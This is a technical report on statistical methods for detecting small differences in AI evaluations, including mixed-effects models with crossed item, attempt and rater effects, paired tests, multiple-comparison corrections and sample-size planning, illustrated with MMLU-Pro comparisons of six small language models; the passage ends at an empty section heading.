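# Statistical methods for detecting small effects in AI evaluations with repeated items and multiple raters

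## The basic statistical model: items, attempts, systems and raters

An AI evaluation tests how an AI behaves by running it on a set of questions or tasks, scoring the results and reporting an average. Developers compare these averages to choose between versions of a product. Safety teams compare them to see whether an update has made harmful answers more frequent, or whether people with access to an AI do better at a dangerous task than people without it. The differences that matter are often small, sometimes two or three percentage points, and the same questions, AI and graders appear many times in the data. Researchers in agriculture, sociology and experimental psychology have long worked with data like this, such as measurements from many plots in one field or many pupils in one school. They usually analyze it with a mixed-effects model, a regression with a separate term for each source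 of variation. AI evaluators now use these models too, often in a Bayesian form.

Because "model" can mean either a neural network or a set of equations, this report uses *system* for the AI model or agent under test and *statistical model* for the equations an analyst fits to the data. An *item* is one question, task, prompt or conversation in the evaluation. An *attempt* is one try at an item by a *subject*, which is either a human participant or a system. *Repeated attempts* at the same item can differ because most systems generate text with some randomness. A *rater* scores attempts and is either a person (a human rater) or a language model with grading instructions (an LLM judge).

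### A gap of two points

Suppose that systems A and B each make four attempts at the same 400 items, and three raters mark every attempt as acceptable or not. A gets 61% and B gets 59%, and we want to know whether the difference is real.

Each average is based on 400 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 marks, which the textbook test for two proportions treats as independent. A yes-or-no mark with a probability near 0.6 has a variance of about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the standard error of the gap (roughly, how far the estimate would typically be from the truth if someone repeated the whole evaluation) is √(2 × 0.24/4,800), or 1.0 percentage point. The observed gap is two standard errors from zero. If the systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur with probability 0.046, so by the usual 5% convention the evaluator would conclude that A is better.

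These 4,800 marks are correlated. Three raters who read the same attempt mostly agree about it, and four attempts by one system at the same item tend to succeed or fail together. If A's training data contained something close to item 17, for example, all twelve of A's marks on that item would go up. One rater may also like A's style of answer, which would raise 1,600 of A's marks. With the invented but plausible numbers worked through below, the standard error that accounts for these correlations is 2.6 points and the p-value is 0.44 instead of 0.046. The textbook test would report a difference between two equally good systems in about 45% of evaluations. Clustered standard errors, which group the scores by item, correct only for the correlation that comes from shared items.

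*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the same mistake with cat food. A manufacturer measures how much cats eat of two recipes over 56 meals, and a simple test on the meals gives p = 0.09. But only seven cats took part. Seven is a small sample for a claim about cats in general, so the evidence is weaker than 56 meals would suggest. But having eight meals from each cat lets the analyst subtract that cat's appetite, which removes noise. Whether the evidence is stronger or weaker overall than the simple test suggests depends on whether cats differ only in how much they eat or also in which recipe they prefer. The same distinction is central to most of what follows about items and raters.

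### Why the items count as a sample

Psychologists treated their participants as a sample for decades before they did the same for the words and sentences in their experiments. Herbert Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, argued that this omission undermined the generalisations they wanted to make. For example, an experimenter might compare nouns and verbs by timing how fast people read 20 of each. Those 40 words are a small sample of many thousands, and some of them are quick to read for reasons unrelated to grammar. An analysis that treats the words as fixed, as if no others existed, can support a claim only about those 40 words. Recruiting more participants does not help, because they all read the same words. In a later summary on Stanford University's page *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark called claims from such analyses "not just false but often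 wildly exaggerated".

A *fixed effect* is a parameter for a difference of direct interest, such as that between system A and system B. A *random effect* is a deviation that belongs to one item, subject or rater, and the analyst treats it as a draw from a distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same two systems but could use other items, with other deviations. Benchmark items fit this description about as well as words do, since few people care about accuracy on 400 particular mathematics problems except as a sign of accuracy on similar ones. *The generalizability crisis* makes the same complaint about tasks and research sites, which psychologists also hope to generalise over but seldom model as random.

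Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that omitting random item effects can, in extreme cases, raise the false-alarm rate to at least ten times its intended level. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. At a nominal 5% level, an analysis with random effects only for subjects found an effect in 31% of experiments with eight subjects and eight items, and in 24% of those with 20 subjects and 40 items. A mixed-effects model with random effects for both subjects and items had false-alarm rates of 8.8% in the smaller design, where its approximate t-test breaks down, and 5.5% in the larger one.

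These figures may not apply to every design. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues that careful experimenters match items across conditions or rotate them, and that this removes most of the bias. In the smaller simulation, each item appeared under only one condition, so chance differences between the sets of items affected the comparison. In AI evaluations, both systems usually answer the same items, so an item that is hard for everyone lowers both averages equally. The items may still happen to suit one system more than the other, and matching can't remove that effect.

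### Subjects and items in one equation

Clark also offered a technical remedy, a test statistic called quasi-F, which researchers could approximate by combining an analysis by subjects with one by items. Baayen and colleagues replaced these two analyses with a single regression in which subjects and items are *crossed*, meaning that every subject sees every item. General treatments of mixed models at the time concentrated on *nested* factors, where each level of one factor occurs within only one level of the other, as pupils do within schools. An AI evaluation has both kinds of factor. Systems, items and raters are crossed, while attempts are nested within each combination of system and item, because system A's third attempt at item 17 does not correspond to system B's third attempt at it.

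Their small constructed example shows what the regression does. Three people each see three words and decide whether they are real words, after another word (the prime) has appeared either a short or a long time before. The first person's reaction to the first word in the short condition took 475 milliseconds. The parts, up to rounding, are:

475 = 522.2 (average) − 19 (short interval) − 28.3 (an easy word) − 26.2 (a fast person) + 11 (this person gains less from the short interval) + 15.4 (noise)

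The −19 is the fixed effect under study. The −28.3 and −26.2 are random intercepts, which raise or lower the results for a word or a person equally in both conditions. The +11 is a *random slope*, a random effect that lets the size of the effect under study vary from person to person. In the cat-food example, the intercept is appetite and the slope is a preference between recipes.

Authors disagree about when to keep the slopes. Baayen and colleagues treat it as an empirical question. In their example, they test whether the slopes improve the fit, get p = 0.23, and drop them, which lowers the standard error of the 19-millisecond effect from 8.3 to 5.5. Barr and colleagues hold that an analyst testing a particular planned effect should keep every slope the design allows, and they report that models with intercepts alone can produce catastrophically high false-alarm rates. The example seems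 to favour Barr's side, because its data were constructed with different slopes for the three people (+11, −12.5 and +1.5 milliseconds). Eighteen observations were too few for the test to detect those slopes, and dropping them cut the stated uncertainty by a third. When two systems share a set of items, the equivalent slope is the system×item term, and it is safer to keep it whether or not a test detects it.

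Machine-learning researchers adopted these methods some years later. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) fitted mixed-effects models to the scores of text-summarisation systems, and credited Robertson and Kanoulas (2012) with the idea of treating test data as random effects. They re-ran a published comparison in which a new training method had beaten a baseline. The new method's best run still beat the baseline's, by 44.72 to 44.15 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. When they varied the training settings over all 30 combinations that the original publication allowed, the new method's average fell to 41.06 while the baseline stayed at 44.15. One setting, the strength of a penalty term, accounted for 15% of the variance in the new method's scores, and the random seed accounted for 0.7%.

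This shows only that the published win held for one setting, not that the baseline is better when both are carefully tuned. The comparison was between training methods, so training runs were a source of variation. When an evaluator tests one released system, training is over, and the variation that matters comes from items, attempts and raters.

### The general equation and the variance of a gap

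With raters included, the equation for a score reads:

score = overall average + system + item + rater + system×item + system×rater + item×rater + attempt noise

System is a fixed effect and the rest are random. The item term is an item's general difficulty, and the rater term is a rater's general leniency. The system×item term is how much an item suits one system in particular, and the system×rater term is how much a rater favors one system in particular. The item×rater term includes effects such as one rater's own interpretation of what question 17 requires. Attempt noise is the chance variation from one run to the next. Each random term has a *variance component*, written V( ), which is the part of the total variance that comes from that term.

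Let n be the number of items, K the number of attempts per item and J the number of raters, and let every rater score every attempt by both systems. The *paired difference* is A's score minus B's score on the same item, and the headline gap is its average over items. In the subtraction the overall average disappears. So do the item terms, since A and B faced the same items, and for the same reason the rater and item×rater terms. The true difference between the systems remains, along with three kinds of luck. Each system's average contains n system×item deviations, and an average of n independent draws has the variance of one draw divided by n. It contains nK runs' worth of attempt noise and J system×rater deviations. Two systems contribute equally, hence the factor of two:

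variance of the gap = 2 × [ V(system×item)/n + V(attempt)/(nK) + V(system×rater)/J ]

The attempt term is not divided by J because all the raters read the same attempts, so adding raters does not reduce attempt noise. With one attempt per item, an analyst cannot separate system×item variance from attempt noise, but this does not harm the estimate of the gap because both terms then have the same divisor.

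The formula assumes that the items and raters are independent random samples from large populations, that both systems have the same variance components, and that no data are missing. It omits a rater's inconsistency on rereading the same text, which would add a term divided by nKJ, and any three-way system×item×rater effect, which would add a term divided by nJ. These simplifications are usually minor. In the example below, a three-way component of 0.01 would raise the standard error from 2.58 to 2.61 points. The formula also treats the variance components as known, which matters more.

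### An invented example

For A and B, suppose the system×item variance is 0.04, the attempt variance is 0.16 and the system×rater variance is 0.0004. These numbers are made up, but the safety evaluation with three LLM judges supplies measured ones. The system×item variance is equivalent to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so individual items favour or disfavour a system by about that much. The attempt variance corresponds to an item that a system gets right 80% of the time. The system×rater variance means that raters' biases for or against particular systems have a standard deviation of two percentage points. It looks negligible beside the attempt variance, which is 400 times as large.

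For 400 items, four attempts and three raters, the item term is 0.04/400 = 0.0001, the attempt term is 0.16/1,600 = 0.0001 and the rater term is 0.0004/3 = 0.00013. The rater term is the largest, even though its variance component is the smallest, because that component is divided by only three. Doubling the sum of the terms and taking the square root gives the standard error of 2.6 points. With a single attempt per item, the standard error is 3.6 points. As the number of items grows, it falls towards 1.6 points but never below, because adding items does not reduce the rater term.

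A standard error is more useful when converted to a *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated probability, here 80% with a two-sided 5% test. A difference is statistically significant in this test when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to exceed that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors.

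| Items | Attempts per item | Raters | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 400 | 4 | 3 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| unlimited | any number | 3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 6,600 | 4 | 30 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The second and third rows use the same number of attempts, but new items improve precision more than repeats of old ones because repeats shrink only the attempt term. Repeats still make sense where a good item costs far more to write than to run. Three raters cannot establish the two-point gap, however many items they rate. That would take 16 raters even with unlimited items, and more with a realistic number.

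The three raters may not be a sample from a larger population. They may be LLM judges that will grade every future version of the system, in which case the evaluator may not care what other judges would think. Treating the raters as fixed is legitimate, but it changes the *estimand*, the quantity that the analysis is meant to estimate. If the claim covers new items but only these raters, the rater term drops out, and with 400 items and four attempts the standard error is 2.0 points and the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points. If the claim covers only these raters and these items, only attempt noise remains, and the figures are 1.4 and 4.0 points. Even then, a gap of two points is well within the noise. It is misleading to use the narrow standard error to claim that A is better than B without saying which raters and items the claim covers.

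It would also be wrong to conclude that A and B are equally good. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, surveyed a neurolinguistics journal and found 58 articles that ran significance tests on the known properties of their own materials or participants. Of these, 47 took a non-significant result to mean that the groups matched. The right method is an *equivalence test*. The evaluator decides in advance how large an effect can be and still count as negligible, say three points either way, and concludes equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds. With a standard error of 2.6 points, the interval extends 4.2 points to each side of the estimate, so even an observed gap of zero would fail the test, and the design can neither establish a small difference nor rule one out.

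### Yes-or-no scores and the logit

Adding and subtracting percentage points works tolerably in the middle of the scale but badly near 0% and 100%. For example, a system with 95% accuracy overall cannot gain 20 points on an item that suits it. The usual solution is to apply the equation to the *logit* of the success probability p, which is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The logit is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, and has no upper or lower limit, so any sum of deviations still converts back to a percentage between 0 and 100. On this scale, going from 90% to 92% is a larger step (0.25) than going from 50% to 52% (0.08). This seems right, because going from 90% to 92% removes a fifth of all failures, while going from 50% to 52% removes only a twenty-fifth.

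The analyst also has to choose a *likelihood*, the probability distribution assumed for the outcome. For successes in K attempts this is the binomial distribution, which already accounts for random variation between attempts, so the model doesn't need a separate term for it. Ordered scores such as 1 to 5 call for an ordered logistic likelihood, and completion times, which are always positive and have a long upper tail, often get a lognormal one. The rest of the equation stays the same. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008), which followed the paper by Baayen and colleagues in the same journal issue, applied crossed random effects to yes-or-no data. With a binomial likelihood, the system effect is estimated in logits, and the analyst has to convert it back to compare it with a gap of two points.

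### Priors, posteriors and partial pooling

The variance formula treats V(system×rater) as known, but three raters are too few to estimate it precisely. The reaction-time example has the same problem because it uses only three words. Baayen and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between words at about 25 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from 6 to 141. When only the rater term remains, a test on three raters has two degrees of freedom, and the threshold for significance is 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable effects in the table are therefore too small, especially in the row with unlimited items.

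This is one reason why evaluators use Bayesian versions of the same equation. The analyst gives each parameter a *prior*, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the likelihood of the data yields the *posterior*, the distribution of the parameter given the data. A *credible interval* is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior, usually 95%. Suppose past comparisons suggest a prior for the gap between A and B centred on zero with a standard deviation of three points, and the data give an estimate of 2 points with a standard error of 2.6. The posterior is then centred at 1.1 points, with a 95% credible interval from −2.7 to 5.0 and a 72% probability that A is the better system. A decision-maker can use that probability more easily than a verdict of "not significant", though it depends on the prior. Three raters provide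 little information about the spread between raters, so the prior for that spread can matter a good deal, and a careful analyst reports the results under more than one prior.

Posteriors for realistic evaluations have no simple formula, so software draws samples from them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the version that Baayen and colleagues describe, the program draws new values for one group of parameters while holding the rest fixed, then moves to the next group, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The uncertainty about the effects therefore includes uncertainty about the variances. The results can be conservative. In their simulation with 20 subjects and 40 items, inference from posterior samples gave false alarms 2.7% of the time instead of the nominal 5%, and detected a real effect 68% of the time, compared with 82% for the t-test.

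Mixed-effects models, Bayesian or not, also perform *partial pooling*. They estimate many groups together, which moves each estimate towards the common mean, and moves it further when the group has less data. Take one system in the invented example, with an average of 60%. The three components used so far account for 0.20 of the total variance of 0.24 and leave 0.04 for general item difficulty, so the system's true success rate varies between items with a variance of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The statistical model multiplies each item's observed deviation from the average by 0.08/(0.08 + 0.16/K), where K is the number of attempts. With four attempts this factor is two thirds, and an item with four successes gets an estimate of 87%, not 100%. With one attempt the factor is one third, and an item with one success gets an estimate of 73%. Partial pooling also explains a puzzle that Baayen and colleagues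 raise about counting parameters. A study with 1,000 subjects and a pool of 10,000 items adds 11,000 random effects but only two variance components. Neither count describes how flexible the statistical model is, because partial pooling limits how closely the random effects can follow the data.

The statistical model assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve, which may be false. If forty of the 400 items have a wrong answer key, both systems will fail them every time, and a bell curve of difficulties will not produce such a cluster. A *posterior predictive check* can detect such failures. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a complete set of scores, repeats this about a thousand times, and compares the simulations with the observed data on a chosen feature, such as the share of items that neither system ever gets right. If that share is 15% in the data and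 never above 8% in the simulations, the assumed distribution of difficulty should be revised. The choice of feature matters because nearly any fitted statistical model will reproduce the overall averages, which were estimated from the same data. Agreement on those averages does not show that the model fits the items at the extremes.

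## Ranking six similar language models on one shared benchmark

A benchmark with an answer key needs no raters, so the analysis involves only systems, items and attempts. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The full benchmark, which *MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced, has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. Some are cleaned-up items from the older MMLU test, and others come from science websites and college exams. The sample kept each discipline's share of the full benchmark, and Mandujano Reyes chose models with similar scores so that the ranking would be uncertain.

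| System | Accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1 | 1.17 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8 | 1.16 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1 | 1.15 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5 | 1.13 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8 | 1.10 |

These systems are old, but newer ones pose the same statistical problem. Adjacent systems in the table differ by less than two points, and the highest and lowest scores are 5.3 points apart.

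### Miller's formulas for one and two systems

The standard errors in the table come from a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends printing the standard error beside every score. Miller treats the items as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Mistral-7B-v0.1 this is √(0.291 × 0.709/1,497), or 1.17 points.

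This formula understates the error when items come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. The clustered standard error adds a correction:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ dᵢdⱼ

Here d is an item's score minus the system's average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If a system tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case, each passage counts as a single observation. If the items within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

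Miller computed both errors for Anthropic's systems on two reading tests (DROP and RACE-H) and on MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages. The last column below shows the number of items divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
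| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

These ratios apply to the score of a single system. The ratio for a gap between two systems can be much smaller, because a passage that is hard for both lowers both scores.

Clustered standard errors also need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of a system's score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. With ten templates, a bootstrap that resamples whole templates (a close relative of the clustered error) produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Coverage was 53% for 40 programming tasks from two code repositories and zero for 40 tasks from one repository, since a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. Qiu proposes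 estimating the correlation within clusters, ρ, from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of items per cluster. For ten templates with ten problems each and ρ = 0.74, the factor is 2.8, and the widened intervals had 93% coverage.

For two systems that answer the same items, Miller recommends the paired difference. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by √n. Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, for example, are 3.8 points apart. On most items both were right or both were wrong, and those items add nothing to the gap. The published gap and standard error imply that Mistral alone was right on about 210 items and Yi alone on about 153. If the two systems were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of √363, or 19, so the observed difference of 57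 is three standard deviations from zero. An unpaired test on the same data gives only 2.35 standard deviations. The calculation from counts is the sign test, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that it agrees closely with both Miller's formula and the bootstrap.

### Repeated attempts and the temperature setting

Repeated attempts reduce only attempt noise, which Wang calls "prediction noise". Wang uses "data noise" to mean the error from sampling the items.

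Miller calculates how much repeated attempts reduce variance when items' probabilities of a correct answer are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The variance of that probability between items is 1/12, and the average variance of a single attempt is 1/6. With K attempts at each of n items, the variance of the score is (1/12 + 1/(6K))/n, which is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value for a single attempt. Two attempts remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and further attempts can't remove more than two thirds. Repeated attempts remove a larger fraction of the variance of a gap between two systems, because pairing has already removed the variance from the difficulty they share. If the systems' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the fraction that remains is (1 + 4/K)/5, so repeated attempts can remove up to four fifths of the variance.

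Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a system's choice of words is, can remove attempt noise without repeated attempts, but it can also increase the variance between items. At temperature zero, the system always picks its most probable answer, so repeated attempts agree. Suppose the items are true-or-false and the system's success rates on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always succeeds on an item it used to get right 60% of the time and always fails on one it used to get right 40% of the time. The variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance was already 1/4, but all of it is now between items, where repeated attempts cannot reduce it.

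Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the success probabilities are uniform between 1/3 and 1, average accuracy is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero, so the evaluator would be measuring a setting that nobody uses. Wang observed the same shift between the two kinds of noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 but was mostly data noise at 0.2 and mostly prediction noise at 0.8. For systems that answer in a single token without reasoning first, Miller instead suggests using the probability that the system gives to the correct answer as the score, which removes attempt noise without changing the system's behaviour.

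Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of systems and found that prediction noise usually made up most of the noise in the paired difference. Averaging and pairing therefore work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two systems near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test with one attempt per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

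An evaluator who wants to measure data variance and attempt variance separately has to correct for small K. The variance of item averages over K attempts includes 1/K of the attempt variance, which the evaluator must subtract to estimate the data variance. In Wang's test on 500 mathematics problems with five attempts each, omitting this step left a typical error of 70% in the estimated data variance, and adding more items did not remove it.

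### From the paired test to a mixed-effects model

Mandujano Reyes put all six systems into one regression:

score = overall average + system + subject + item + residual

The regression treats system as a fixed effect and subject and item as random effects, with items nested in subjects. Each system answered each item once, so the residual combines the system×item term and the attempt noise from the general equation. The subject and item terms cancel in the paired difference, so the regression compares systems using the same differences as the paired test. With two systems, the regression's F statistic equals the square of the paired t statistic, so the two methods always lead to the same conclusion.

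The first version of this analysis left out the item term and had a random effect for subject alone. Mandujano Reyes reports the mistake and its consequences:

| | Subject only | Subject and item |
|---|---|---|
| Subject variance | 0.0110 | 0.0106 |
| Item variance | – | 0.0572 |
| Residual variance | 0.1834 | 0.1265 |
| Standard error of a gap (points) | 1.57 | 1.30 |

The standard error of a gap between two systems is √(2 × residual variance/n). Without an item term, differences in item difficulty stay in the residual and count as noise, even though all the systems faced the same items. The resulting standard error is 1.57 points, close to the 1.6 points of an unpaired test. Adding the item term moves 0.057 out of the residual variance and lowers the standard error to 1.30 points, close to the typical 1.28 points of the direct paired tests. The p-value of the overall test for any difference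 among the six systems also falls, from 0.013 without the item term to 0.0005 with it.

The regression assumes the same residual variance for every pair, but the directly computed errors range from 1.13 points (Yi-6B and its chat version) to 1.40 (Qwen1.5 and Mistral-7B-v0.1). It also assumes bell-shaped residuals, even though each score is either 0 or 1. Mandujano Reyes checked the overall result with the Friedman test, which uses only ranks, and got the same p-value. A logistic mixed model, like the one in NIST's analysis of 22 language models, avoids the assumption of bell-shaped residuals.

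Omitting the system×subject term matters more. If one system is relatively strong in law and another in chemistry, their item-level differences are correlated within subjects, and random intercepts for subject and item cannot represent this. If these subject-specific strengths had a standard deviation of two points, then over 14 subjects of equal size they would add 2 × 0.0004/14 to the variance of the gap between two systems, raising its standard error from 1.30 to 1.50 points.

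Whether this matters depends on the estimand. An analyst can treat the 14 subjects as fixed when estimating performance on MMLU-Pro, since every sample with the same subject proportions contains all of them, but not when estimating academic knowledge in general. Qiu gives an example with MATH-500, whose mathematics problems are grouped by subject and difficulty level. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when each sample contained only 12 of the 35 groups, and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of groups.

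### Fifteen comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of six systems takes 15 tests, and each test at the 5% level adds another chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests is the *family-wise error rate*. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good systems on 400 items, 2,000 times over. The six uncorrected pairwise tests among them gave at least one false alarm in 19.2% of the simulations. This is lower than the 26.5% expected from six independent tests because the pairwise tests overlap, with each system appearing in three of them. For six equally good systems, the rate is about 37%, calculated from the distribution of the gap between the best and worst scores.

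The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, and it lowered the simulated rate to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects at least as much. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Five of the 15 MMLU-Pro pairs are significant before correction:

| Higher score | Lower score | Gap (points) | Paired p | Holm threshold | Survives |
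|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | <0.001 | 0.0033 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0038 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | no |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | – | no |

Three pairs remain significant under either correction, and none of them are adjacent in the ranking. With unpaired standard errors, only the 5.3-point gap would pass the Bonferroni threshold. Mandujano Reyes remarks that pairing barely affects which comparisons are significant, since unpaired tests also find five, but this is true only before correction.

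The third pair narrowly misses significance in the mixed-effects model, where its p-value is 0.0034 and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as an example of how a borderline claim can depend on the choice between two sound procedures. The choice of correction matters just as much. The same p-value passes Holm's third threshold of 0.0038, and Tukey's adjustment, which is designed for comparing all pairs, raises it to 0.040, which is also significant. Bonferroni leaves two significant pairs in the mixed-effects model and three in the paired tests, but that difference deserves little weight.

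Larger benchmarks have the same problem at smaller gaps. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine systems, using their published MMLU scores on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between systems adjacent in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant, though all three would have been significant without the correction. Only the average scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests. A paired analysis might separate some of these adjacent systems.

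*APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports a more decisive ranking of nine recent systems from at most 160 tasks per pair. After correction for multiple comparisons, 34 of the 36 pairwise differences remained significant, and the other two were between neighbours in the ranking, 1.2 and 1.9 points apart. One reason is that the scoring made item-level differences less variable. The published intervals imply a variance of 0.05 to 0.07, compared with about 0.245 for right-or-wrong answers on MMLU-Pro. Another reason is that the paper uses a more lenient correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences instead of the chance of having any.

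The analyst also has to decide which tests belong to one family. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 systems by the performance of the code they write, treats the 78 pairs of systems on each metric as one family. Someone who planned a single comparison in advance needs no correction. Testing only neighbours in a ranking does not reduce the family in the same way, because the scores determine which systems are neighbours. The UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian analysis of an agent benchmark uses partial pooling instead of corrected thresholds.

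### When the software reports a variance of zero

In a separate simulation of clustered data, Mandujano Reyes got a *singular fit*. The software estimated both variance components as exactly zero, which silently reduced the mixed-effects model to an ordinary regression without clustering.

This happens because a variance cannot be negative, but the calculation behind it sometimes gives a negative value. Roughly, the software subtracts the variance that noise within clusters would produce from the observed variance between cluster averages. For one system's scores on 1,497 items in 14 equal subjects, noise alone would give the subject averages a variance of about 0.0017. If true accuracy also varied between subjects with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, or a variance of 0.0005, the expected total would be 0.0022. But 14 averages measure a variance so imprecisely that the observed value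 would fall below 0.0017 in about three samples out of ten, and the software would then report a subject variance of zero.

A zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that the variance is zero. The harm depends on which term is estimated as zero. A zero subject variance barely changes the gap between two systems, because subject difficulty cancels in the subtraction. A zero item variance returns the standard error to its unpaired value. Neither estimate was zero in the six-system data, where the subject variance was 0.0106, equivalent to a standard deviation of ten points.

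Some software hides the problem by deleting zero components automatically. *Conditional Model Selection in Mixed-Effects Models with cAIC4* (2018) describes a function that does this until none are left, and returns an ordinary linear model if no random effects remain. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) recommends simplifying the model when the data cannot support all the random effects. The analyst first sets the correlations between random effects to zero, then drops components that are not significant. This conflicts with the view of Barr and colleagues that a planned test should keep every slope the design allows. If a particular component matters to the conclusion, *Parsimonious Mixed Models* recommends collecting more data where possible.

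Mandujano Reyes avoided the singular fit by computing Miller's clustered standard error directly from the scores, which doesn't require estimating a variance component. In three simulated settings with 250 clusters, the clustered standard error averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one. A Bayesian analyst can instead use a prior that rules out a variance of exactly zero, but with few clusters the result then depends on that prior.

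### How many items a one-point gap needs

With a standard error of 1.28 points, the minimum detectable effect for one planned comparison is 2.8 × 1.28, or 3.6 points. Eleven of the 15 observed gaps are smaller than that. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so detecting a gap of one point requires 1,497 × 3.6², or about 19,000 items. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items, and running all of them would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 1.3 points.

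Miller's formula for planning an evaluation gives the same answer:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the item-level difference)/δ²

Here δ is the gap to be detected, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap requires 969 items, assuming a variance of 1/9 and no attempt noise, and he suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. With the variance of 0.245 seen on MMLU-Pro, the same gap requires about 2,100 items.

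A Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.94 standard errors, which increases the minimum detectable effect on the 1,497 items from 3.6 to 4.8 points. Detecting a one-point gap would then require about 35,000 items.

Repeated attempts might reduce these numbers, but the released MMLU-Pro predictions contain only one answer per item, so we can't tell from them how much of the 0.245 variance is attempt noise. If two thirds of it were, ten attempts per item would cut the variance to 0.098, and a single one-point comparison would need about 7,700 items, fewer than the benchmark contains. Wang's measurements on other benchmarks make a large share plausible, but repeats would barely help if the systems answered almost deterministically.

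Wang also suggests a shortcut for planning, based on the observation that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one system's score. Here the shortcut gives 1.15 points when the true figure is 1.28, so it would underestimate the required number of items by about a fifth. Guessing may explain part of the difference. Wang notes that on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, systems that score near chance behave more like independent guessers, which makes the paired error larger.

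All these figures treat the questions as a sample from an unlimited pool of similar ones. If the claim covers only the 12,032 existing items, the standard error falls by up to 6%, because a sample of 1,497 contains an eighth of them. This finite-population correction matters more when a design uses a large share of the items in a few sources. Qiu found that leaving it out made predictions of the relative spread of scores wrong by 13% to 35%.

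### Where the normal approximation fails

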